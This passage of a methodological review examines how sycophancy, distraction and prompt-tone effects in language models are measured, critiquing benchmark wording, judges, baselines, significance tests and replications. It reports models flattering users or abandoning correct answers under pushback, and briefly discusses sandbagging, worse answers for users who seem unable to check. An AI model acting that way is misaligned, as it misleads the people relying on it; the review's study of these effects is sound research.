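| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 / 8 |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 / 0 |

Judged by the last wording, most of these models resist a user who seeks agreement. With both options listed, the confident tag makes little difference on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 91% of the neutral questions in the first wording, so the tag could hardly raise its rate, but when both options were listed, the tag raised its agreement from 56% to 85%. The effect of "right?" is the difference between the agreement rates with the tag and with the neutral question, and the neutral rate changes more with the wording. None of the three neutral questions is the correct one, so the three results are different measurements, and none of them shows that the others are inflated.

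Comparing the two tags with each other removes the need for the neutral question. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in at least 97% of the models under every wording, by 21 to 30 points on average. Some of that gap may come from a difference in meaning, since a model can consistently agree that each of the two cats' names might be the better choice, but not that each one is.

Yes-or-no answers add another bias. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and found that pushback often made "no" more likely in answer to either question. In the largest case, the combined shift was 26 points. A benchmark that asks only one of the two questions would include half of that shift in its sycophancy rate, inflating or deflating the rate depending on the question.

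### Repeated pressure and correlated turns

Extra rounds of pressure can raise a flip rate just as extra attempts raise a jailbreak rate. If a model had an independent 5% chance of shifting its position on each turn without any pressure, 23% of five-turn conversations would contain a shift. The rate would be lower for models that tend to repeat their earlier answers, but measuring it requires control conversations of the same length without pressure.

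The measured sycophancy rate also depends on which model judges the replies. Schessl (2026), in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, had two models judge the same 50 SYCON-Bench conversations, in which a user insisted on a false premise to Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o judged that Sonnet gave way in 72% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 put the figure at 40%. The judges disagreed mainly because a reply can politely sidestep a false premise without clearly accepting it. In debates, where Sonnet starts from a stated position, both judges put the rate at about 85%.

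Researchers who analyse conversations turn by turn face a further problem, because each turn depends on the ones before it. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) claims that 42% of findings from such analyses may be spurious. Schessl examined 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbot platforms, looking for associations between 66 measures of the text, such as how quickly its meaning shifts, and labels for manipulative behaviour. When the analysis treated all 11,639 pairs of turns as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. After a correction for the dependence between turns, only 47 remained significant, a drop of 42%.

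Part of the correction replaces the number of turns n with an effective number:

effective n = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one turn's value and the next. In Schessl's example, 200 turns with ρ = 0.8 carry as much information as about 22 independent ones. Correcting for this raises the p-value of a 0.15 correlation between a measure and a label from 0.034 to 0.51, but the correlation itself stays at 0.15. Dependence between turns therefore doesn't inflate an effect directly, but ignoring it makes weak evidence look strong. If researchers then report only the significant results, the winner's curse inflates the published effects.

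The 42% comes from a study of manipulation detection, so it isn't an estimate for sycophancy research, and a result that loses its significance may still be true. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Schessl's breakdown by type of measure, which gives 14% for three families and 33% for the other seven. But the associations that survived the correction held up better, with 57% appearing again in conversations that Schessl had set aside in advance, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the uncorrected test. Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers with turn-by-turn statistics and found that 26 didn't account for the dependence between turns.

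### One name for several behaviours

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they studied by whether the model defers to the user's claims or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a factual or logical error, 30 open agreement with an opinion, 12 open praise of the user's character or abilities, and only one the subtle lowering of standards for a user. Some papers covered several behaviours.

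How a benchmark defines sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval but the least in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for advice on personal problems. SycEval measures whether a model changes its answer to a factual question after a rebuttal, and it compared only three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. ELEPHANT measures whether a model validates users, gives vague advice and accepts their framing of a conflict. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other, so "Gemini is sycophantic" is too vague a claim to test, and the conflicting rankings are not evidence that either benchmark inflates its rates.

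The 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed also disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophancy, especially when a model softens its feedback or avoids criticism. Still, 94.3% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

Even two tests that look for changed answers may not measure the same thing. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, the rankings of ten models under an opposing opinion and under a bare challenge were almost uncorrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when the user was fairly confident of the opposite view, but by 5 when the user said only "I don't think your answer is right". Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second.

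There is some evidence that a user's stated opinion and the question "Are you sure?" influence models through different mechanisms. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A stated opinion acted through a set of early attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of the text. "Are you sure?" acted through other heads, which suppressed the model's original answer.

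### What the human comparison fixes

Cheng and colleagues report that eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Using a human baseline improves on counting affirmations alone, since good advice often includes agreement. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a model that endorsed actions at the same rate would show no excess.

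The phrase "49% more often" is easy to misread as a relative increase. On the advice questions, the models' average excess over humans was 48, and The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the individual models' results as 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. The models therefore endorsed the user about 87% of the time, compared with about 39% for humans. A 49% relative increase would bring the models to only about 58%, so the headline understates the gap.

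The figure also combines different kinds of comparison. According to Stanford (2026), the university where most of the team works, it covers the advice questions and a set of posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human baseline was 0% because of how the posts were chosen, though individual readers presumably sided with some of these writers and were outvoted. A model that chose its verdicts at random would also have scored about 50%, so this result could reflect either a bias towards the user or poor judgement. Telling the two apart would require posts in which the community sided with the writer. The models also endorsed 47% of a third set, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, but this set had no human comparison.

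The rates for the advice questions exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed the user's action nor clearly declined to affirm it. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted. If that model endorsed the user's action in 87% of those, it did so explicitly in about a quarter of all its replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), calls the focus on explicit affirmation conservative, because a neutral reply can also imply approval. That is plausible, but the 87% still covers only the replies in which a model took a side.

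The choice of human baseline also matters. The human replies came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit answers, and probably reflect American norms, according to the earlier version. Friends might be more supportive than either group. Meng (2026) questioned the study's methods and interpretation in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, and Cheng and colleagues conceded in their response in *Science* that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". People use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Cheng and colleagues added that the result held up against the judgements of online crowdworkers, but that nobody yet knows how AI would compare with people closer to the user.

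A November 2026 experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes*, used live human advisers instead. Participants rated the AI adviser's sycophancy at 5.68 on average and the human adviser's at 4.81, a moderate difference of 0.63 standard deviations. Perceived sycophancy isn't the same as the share of affirming replies, so the sizes can't be compared, but the difference is in the same direction. Models almost certainly affirm users more than these groups of people do. How much of the excess is undeserved depends on what a good adviser would have said, and popular opinion is only a rough guide to that.

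### Where rates may be too low

An average over many questions can hide a strong effect on those the model is unsure about. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points overall. On the ten stories where its verdicts had varied most between attempts, the effect was 91.7 points, even after subtracting the changes that occurred without pushback. Ten stories is a small sample, but nine of the ten models in the main comparison showed the same pattern. People often seek advice because a matter is unclear, so the average may understate the sycophancy they encounter.

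Taking only a model's most likely answer can hide sycophancy altogether. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of attempts, its most likely response is still to keep its original answer, so a test that always selects the likeliest response will produce a rate of 0%. Short conversations can also hide sycophancy, since a model that keeps its answer through five objections may change it after the tenth.

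A fixed wording may also stop detecting sycophancy as models change. In five of the six model families that Parikh compared, the newest releases resisted the tag question "Luna is the better choice, right?" when the oldest had not. But 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than in the neutral condition, by 24 points on average, when the user stated "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice. Compared with the neutral condition, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with the tag question and 48 points more with the statement. A developer who tested only the tag question would conclude that the model was no longer sycophantic.

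## Are distraction effects inflated?

A distraction test only adds irrelevant text to a problem, so the correct answer stays the same. A related test changes the names and numbers in the problem, for example from "Anna buys 4 pens" to "Omar buys 17 pens", and the correct answer changes to match. If accuracy falls on the rewritten problem, the model may have memorised the original or may struggle with larger numbers, but irrelevant text did not cause the drop. The two tests are easy to confuse, partly because an influential 2024 study ran both.

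### GSM-Symbolic and its two tests

That study is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a team mostly at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. The models ranged from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. Most scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some original questions had leaked into the training data, and they hypothesised that the models of the time were incapable of "genuine logical reasoning".

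The second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted those five from the total. Compared with the same kind of problem without the clause, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview.

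The abstract gives the largest drop as "up to 65%". This is how many percentage points Phi-3-mini fell from its 83.7% score on the original GSM8K questions, so it includes about 3 points that the model had already lost to renumbering. The relative loss of accuracy is 78%.

The results of the renumbering test also contain a probable copying error. Five base models have exactly the same variant scores and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma 7B scored 50% on the originals and its tuned version 33%, yet both have 25.6% on the variants. Gemma 7B's resulting drop of 24 points is the largest in that test.

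### The 2026 re-evaluation

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the renumbering test on 20 of the 25 models, all open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models and one they couldn't get to run.

Their main objection is that 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent tests. A model that can't answer a question about compound discounts will probably fail most of its 50 variants, just as repeated runs of one prompt tend to agree. Each model also gives only 100 answers to the original questions, so generating more variants makes only the variant side of the comparison more precise.

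Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed model to each language model's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u(question)

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u(question) is a *random intercept*, a separate adjustment for each of the 100 questions, which lowers the predicted chance of success on all 51 versions of a hard question. With difficulty accounted for, b measures the effect of being a variant. The odds ratio, e to the power b, is the factor by which the odds of success change on a variant. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.33. If that model has a 90% chance of solving an original question, its odds are 9 to 1, and on a variant they fall to about 3 to 1, a 75% chance.

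To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 questions drawn at random with replacement, along with all their variants. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.11 to 0.79.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop at the 5% level, and none rose significantly. Only phi-2, an early Microsoft model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, still showed a significant drop after a correction for running 20 tests.

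The other models may also have been affected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20, and the test was too weak to detect small changes. The eight significant drops were all at least 6.9 points, while Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points and narrowly missed significance. The average drop across all 20 models was 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 in the figures Mirzadeh and colleagues published for the same models. The re-evaluation makes the original drops look much less certain but hardly any smaller, at least on average. Individual models changed a lot, and Gemma 7B's 24-point drop shrank to 0.3. The eight significant drops average 9.2 points, which is another example of the winner's curse.

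All 20 models answered the same 100 original questions, so their 19 drops are not the overwhelming evidence that 19 drops in 20 independent tests would be. If those questions happen to be easier than their variants, every model will tend to do worse on the variants because of the difference in difficulty, not because of memory or reasoning.

Długosz and colleagues found such a reason: the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed that the answers were slightly longer but considered this harmless, since Gemma 2 9B got 98.3% of its individual calculations right on the variants, compared with 98.9% on the originals.

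To test whether the larger numbers mattered, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits, and put the total into the mixed model. In four of the eight models with significant drops, larger numbers were associated with more errors. With this total included, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight, though not quite the same four. In those four models, the estimated effect of being a variant (b in the formula) shrank by about a fifth to a half but did not disappear. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the drop in some models. They explain none of it in the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which fits what Mirzadeh and colleagues had found about that family's arithmetic.

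Phi-2 is the clearest case of a problem with arithmetic. When the researchers asked it to write a short program instead of calculating the answer itself, its 20-point drop became a 3.6-point gain with one prompt and a 2.2-point loss with another, neither of them significant.

Długosz and colleagues explicitly excluded the irrelevant clauses from their study. Their results cover only renumbering in small open models from 2023 and 2024, so they give no reason to doubt that the kiwi clause misleads models.

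### One sample or two?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) had earlier criticized the significance test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. That test, a one-sample t-test, compares the 50 variant scores (one for each set of 100 variants) with the score on the originals, which it treats as an exact number. Ivanova and colleagues argued that the originals are a sample too, so the comparison needs a two-sample test.

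The choice makes a large difference. In the original results, Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the 100 originals and an average of 82.1% on the variant sets, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

| Test | Standard error of the 5.9-point drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample: 3.38 / √50 | 0.48 points | 12.3 |
| Two-sample: √(0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.821 × 0.179/5,000) | 3.3 points | 1.8 |

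The first result is significant beyond any doubt, and the second is not (p ≈ 0.07).

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, conceding that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues but rejecting those assumptions. A two-sample test treats each answer as a weighted coin toss. In their view, someone who has truly understood a question will solve every version of it, and someone who hasn't will solve none, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for. They compare this to a pupil who scores 50% on a test by solving all the grade-school questions and none of the high-school ones. They also don't believe extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point, and leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

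They are right that a model's understanding is unreliable, whatever its average score, if it solves one version of a question and fails another that differs only in the names. They showed that Gemma 2 9B does this, and tests of average scores can neither confirm nor refute that finding.

But the argument doesn't justify the one-sample test, which treats the original score as exact even though the variant sets differ from one another by several points. If we compared each of Phi-3.5-mini's 50 variant sets with the other 49 in the same way, about three in four would differ "significantly". It is fairer to compare the originals with the spread of the variant sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the originals are about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and roughly one variant set in 25 would score that high by chance. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a difference of 12 standard errors.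 The two-sample test is also flawed, because it doesn't account for the originals and variants coming from the same questions. The mixed model does, and on a fresh run of Phi-3.5-mini it gave p = 0.013 before correction for multiple tests.

### The red-herring experiment

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is the best-designed of the recent distraction studies. Akimitsu wrote two versions of each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. One version had an added passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, typically 37 words in a problem of about 226. Each version came with and without a request to explain the answer. Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max, answered all four forms of every problem five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

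The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. The standard error was 2.7 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 18 points. Akimitsu clustered the errors by problem and by model, to allow for similarities between responses to the same problem or from the same model. If all the responses had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the problems, since clustering by problem alone gives a standard error of 2.6 points. There were only 60 problems, so a different set might have produced a noticeably different effect.

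The drop appeared in 37 of the 38 models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, and the most affected model lost 27.3. Lenient grading is unlikely to explain the drop. A second judge agreed with the first on 97.6% of the responses they both graded, and the drop was larger, at 21.0 points, on answers that a fixed rule could mark.

The control version has no extra passage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of a longer text. Akimitsu also shares the problems only on request, to stop developers from training on them, so readers of the paper can't judge how misleading the passages are.

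Akimitsu also asked whether models that reason before answering are better protected. The 17 models that do so by default lost 11.4 points. Sixteen that can reason but didn't under the test's settings lost 12.8, and five with no such ability lost 13.9. These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.67). The paper's section heading, "Reasoning Ability Confers No Protection", is stronger than the evidence. The estimated gap between the first group and the last is 2.6 points with a standard error of 3.0, so the data are compatible with reasoning reducing the loss by up to about 8 points or increasing it by about 3. Akimitsu acknowledges in the text that this is a null result and not evidence that the groups are alike.

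### Larger drops in two distractor benchmarks

Two benchmarks from January 2026 report much larger effects. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added distractors to school mathematics problems in Bangla and tested small open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of problems, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, a loss of 40.7 points. Five standard models lost an average of 25 points across two sets of problems, and two reasoning models lost 17.

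Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built NoisyBench from 11 existing test sets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They tested seven models with three kinds of distractor: a random document, a random chat history, and a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question. Their abstract reports "a catastrophic performance drop of up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models.

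The 80% drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored lowest of the seven models when there were no distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was 38%. Both figures are relative drops in a harmonic mean, an average that the lowest score can dominate. The 8B model's harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Much of this came from a single test of retail customer-service tasks, where its score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of 22 points, or 45% in relative terms, which is still large.

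The ordinary averages also combine tasks with very different results. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.6 points on one set of search questions and 51 on another.

These results and Akimitsu's 12 points could both be right despite the gap between them, because the distractions differ in strength. Akimitsu added one passage to each problem. The Bangla problems contain an average of 2.7 distractors, each tied to the people, objects or events in the story. In NoisyBench, the distractor may be an entire document. The models also differ, and small ones often lose more points. No single study measures the effect of all irrelevant text on all models, so a percentage means little without a description of the text and the model.

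### How selection enters

A distraction effect can grow at two points before anyone calculates it: when researchers choose the distractors and when they choose the problems.

Reporting only the most damaging of many distractors inflates the effect, just as reporting only the best of many jailbreak settings does. Suppose a researcher tries 30 irrelevant sentences, each on a fresh set of 100 problems, and the true effect of every sentence is to lower accuracy from 80% to 75%. The worst of them will appear to lower accuracy by about 14 points instead of 5. Even if a sentence is still the most damaging on new problems, its effect overstates how much stray text will disturb an ordinary user.

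Filtering is a milder form of selection, and whether it inflates an effect depends on the criterion. Al Nazi and colleagues generated three distracting versions of each of 1,250 problems. GPT-4.1 and a human expert then checked that the answer was still correct, and 3,685 of the 3,750 versions passed. This filter reduces inflation, because a distractor that changes the right answer would cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that might help a model solve the problem. This could inflate the measured drop, because it takes out possible gains and leaves the losses. But it removed only 2.7% of the data, so it could add at most about 3 points to a drop of more than 20.

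Both teams did, however, choose *kinds* of distractor that they expected to be hard, as did Mirzadeh and colleagues. One of their questions asks how much more the loaves cost, and a clause in it mentions a plan to donate some of the loaves and muffins. A careful person might also wonder why the question brings up the donation. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people, so it's unclear how much of the drop reflects a weakness that people don't share.

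A model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves, so the measured drop in accuracy depends on which problems are included. Researchers sometimes keep only the problems that a model first answered correctly, which raises the measured drop for the same reason that challenging only correct answers raises a flip rate. The table shows how much this selection changes the effect of the red herring in Akimitsu's results, using the responses for which the models had also rated the problem's difficulty.

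| Pairs of model and problem included | Number of pairs | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,157 | 12.6 points |
| Solved at least once in ten attempts without the red herring | 1,718 | 17.1 points |
| Solved at least 20% of the time | 1,616 | 18.5 points |
| Solved at least half the time | 1,394 | 21.4 points |

The first step, from 12.6 to 17.1, has two causes, which a rough calculation can separate. If the excluded pairs had also failed every time with the red herring, removing them would have raised the average drop to 15.8 points. The remaining 1.3 points imply that models solved about 5% of the excluded problems with the red herring, after failing all ten attempts without it. These models probably had a small chance of success all along and were unlucky in the ten attempts used for selection, rather than being helped by the red herring. Conversely, some of the pairs that stayed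 in were lucky in those attempts. Using one set of attempts to select pairs and another to measure the baseline would remove this part of the effect.

The other part is a change in the quantity being estimated. The full sample measures how much accuracy a user loses on problems like these, including the ones too hard for the model. The restricted sample comes closer to measuring how often a distraction ruins an answer the model could have given. Akimitsu uses the full sample for the headline figure, which is the more cautious choice. Starting from solved problems may be reasonable, but readers can't compare the resulting drop with Akimitsu's 12 points.

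### Relative and absolute increases

The choice of scale also affects how large these drops look. The table gives results from the four distraction studies in three forms. The NoisyBench figures are ordinary averages with hard negatives, and the Bangla figures come from the larger of the two problem sets.

| Study and model | Accuracy without → with distraction | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Errors multiplied by |
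|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-NoOp, Phi-3-mini | 80.7% → 18.0% | 62.7 | 78% | 4.2 |
| GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o | 94.9% → 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% | 7.2 |
| GSM-NoOp, o1-preview | 92.7% → 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% | 3.1 |
| Bangla problems, Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% → 13.0% | 40.7 | 76% | 1.9 |
| Bangla problems, Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% → 66.9% | 14.2 | 18% | 1.8 |
| NoisyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% → 57.0% | 23.2 | 29% | 2.2 |
| Red herring, 38 models | 58.7% → 46.3% | 12.4 | 21% | 1.3 |

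GPT-4o lost half as many points as Phi-3-mini, yet its errors multiplied by 7.2 and Phi-3-mini's by only 4.2, because GPT-4o made so few errors to begin with. The fewer errors a model starts with, the larger a given rise looks in relative terms. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 4%, an author can truthfully report a 300% increase, although only three more answers in 100 are wrong. A low error rate is also hard to measure precisely. On 200 problems, a rate of 1% is two errors, and if chance had made it four, the same final rate would be a 100% increase.

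The share of correct answers lost has the opposite bias, because it is larger when initial accuracy is low. It can also change with the choice of baseline. Akimitsu describes the 12.3-point loss as about a quarter of the models' mean accuracy, but that mean of 52.5% includes responses to the problems with red herrings. The loss is about a fifth of the accuracy on problems without red herrings.

All of these scales are valid, and which is most useful depends on how someone uses the model. Percentage points directly show the number of extra errors, which matters to someone who checks every answer by hand. A fourfold increase in errors may be the right warning for someone who relies on a very accurate model without checking.

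Whether a study finds an effect can depend on the scale used to measure the loss in accuracy. In Akimitsu's experiment, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for those that can't reason in this way. In percentage points, the losses are too similar to tell apart. As a share of correct answers, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others 31%, so reasoning appears to protect against distraction. But the reasoning models' errors grew by 34% and the others' by 25%, which suggests the opposite. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper reports both accuracy rates.

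## Do reported effects reappear when others repeat the experiment?

Researchers can also check a published effect by running the experiment again. If the effect doesn't reappear, the likely reason depends on what they changed.

### Same code, new items or another model

The closest kind of repeat uses the original code, prompts and items on the original model. If the result is very different, the published account is wrong or incomplete, or the provider has changed the model. Souly and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the Scots Gaelic request, and their result suggested that the published opening lines misrepresented the full replies. A matching result doesn't prove the original right, because a lenient judge will inflate the rate both times.

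Repeating an experiment on the same model with new questions tests whether the effect extends beyond the original ones. If the effect vanishes, the original questions were probably unusual, or someone chose the questions or prompts because they gave a strong result. The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic reused the original questions, so it couldn't test this.

Repeating an experiment on another model tests how widely the claim applies. If the effect does not reappear, that is a good reason to stop generalising about "language models", but only weak evidence against the original result.

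The terms for these repeats vary. Vaugrante and colleagues use "reproducibility" for reanalysing the original data and "replication" for collecting new data. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Association for Computing Machinery, which calls a result reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the other team can obtain it with its own.

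### Five prompting techniques on six models

In June 2024 Vaugrante and colleagues tested five published techniques with new questions and mostly newer models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They picked 150 questions by hand from each of five sets of reasoning problems because the sets contain many faulty questions; in one set, 10.9% had punctuation errors. They ran every model at temperature zero, graded the answers with fixed rules and GPT-4o, and checked the grades by hand. They then used a chi-square test to compare the number of correct answers with and without each technique.

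Four of the techniques should improve a model's answers.

| Technique | Original claim | Result over all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 36% on average | No change (p = 0.80) |
| Telling the model it is an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | Up 1% (p = 0.21) |
| Adding an emotional phrase | Up 115%, or 2.58% averaged over all phrases and tasks | Up 1% (p = 0.74) |
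| Repeating the question | Up 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant gains on the two Llama 3 models only |

The expert claim was about the general quality of answers, so a test of accuracy doesn't directly contradict it. The results were null except for repeating the question. The chi-square values for the Llama models (13.1 and 19.4) imply gains of roughly 7 to 10 points, which are too large to dismiss as a chance result from running many tests.

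The fifth technique concerns *sandbagging*, a vulnerability Perez and colleagues had reported in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. Vaugrante and colleagues put an invented biography of a very educated or very uneducated user before each question. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography (p = 0.20 and 0.27), and was 0.1% higher for the uneducated users than for the educated ones. This is good evidence against a large effect on reasoning problems in these models. But Perez and colleagues had used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a user's apparent education may matter more there.

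### Could the study have found modest effects?

If about 80% of answers are correct, a test that treats them as independent has the following sensitivity.

| Comparison | Answers per condition | Smallest significant difference | Difference found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one problem set | 150 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| One model, all problem sets | 750 | 4.0 points | 5.8 points |
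| All six models | 4,500 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

The last row is somewhat optimistic because the 4,500 answers come from only 750 questions. However, a chi-square test does not account for both conditions using the same questions, and a paired test would have been more sensitive.

The study could easily have detected a 36% improvement, so the null result for step-by-step prompting is informative about these models. It was much less able to detect small effects. Repeating the question originally produced a gain of about 2.7 points on GPT models. A test of one model would detect a gain of that size only about a quarter of the time, so its failure to reappear on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence against it. The average gain from emotional phrases in the original data, about 2 points at this accuracy, would be significant in roughly two out of three repeats across all six models. Vaugrante and colleagues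 therefore give strong evidence against the headline claims but only moderate evidence against the small average effects behind them.

### Rude and emotional prompts

A later claim about tone shows how quickly such a finding can change. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The very rude versions began with lines such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% to 84.8%. In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report the results of rerunning the 50 questions in February 2026 and of testing 570 more from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge.

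| Tone (GPT-4o) | 50 questions, 2025 | 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

The 4-point advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank to 0.4 points on the original questions and 0.2 on the new ones. In both runs of the 50 questions, very polite prompts differed significantly from neutral ones, but they did worse in 2025 (p = 0.0024) and better in 2026 (p = 0.023).

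The tests compared ten runs of the same questions, so they accounted for variation between runs but not between questions. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain two significant results in opposite directions. Something else had probably changed, such as the model behind the name "GPT-4o", and neither paper gives a dated version. The 2025 result was already weak evidence about questions in general. Its four-point difference equals two questions out of 50, and even if rude prompts changed two answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, an exact paired test would give p = 0.5.

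Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, are another reason to be cautious about findings from only 50 questions. Very rude prompts raised its accuracy by 8 points over neutral ones on the 50-question set but lowered it by 3.9 points on the large one.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, an independent team (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the claim on three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They used the same kinds of prefix on 1,446 questions and calculated their intervals from differences between questions. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five. Only three of the 36 differences were significant, when chance alone would produce about two, and very rude prompts did worse in all three. When the team combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, no 95% interval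 included an advantage for rudeness of more than 1.7 points. This is strong evidence against a 4-point benefit on these models, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o had one in 2025.

Adding emotional sentences to prompts also has little effect on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing six emotions before questions from six test sets. On GSM8K, accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.5 points across four open models. Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions, and effects varied most on questions about social situations, with no emotion consistently best. Paraphrasing the GSM8K questions lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so a replication that rewords its questions can change accuracy by more than the effect it is meant to test.

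By contrast, Patel and Liang (2026) report in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive emotional prompts make answers more accurate and more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues found small effects on accuracy but didn't measure sycophancy, so their results don't test the second finding.

### Threats

Threats have larger and less consistent effects. In the 570-question test by Dobariya and Kumar, prefixes such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on GPT-5 nano, 6.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 2.1 on GPT-4o, compared with neutral prompts. They raised it by 1.3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two largest drops are too big to be explained by the choice of questions, but the two smaller changes might not reappear with a new set.

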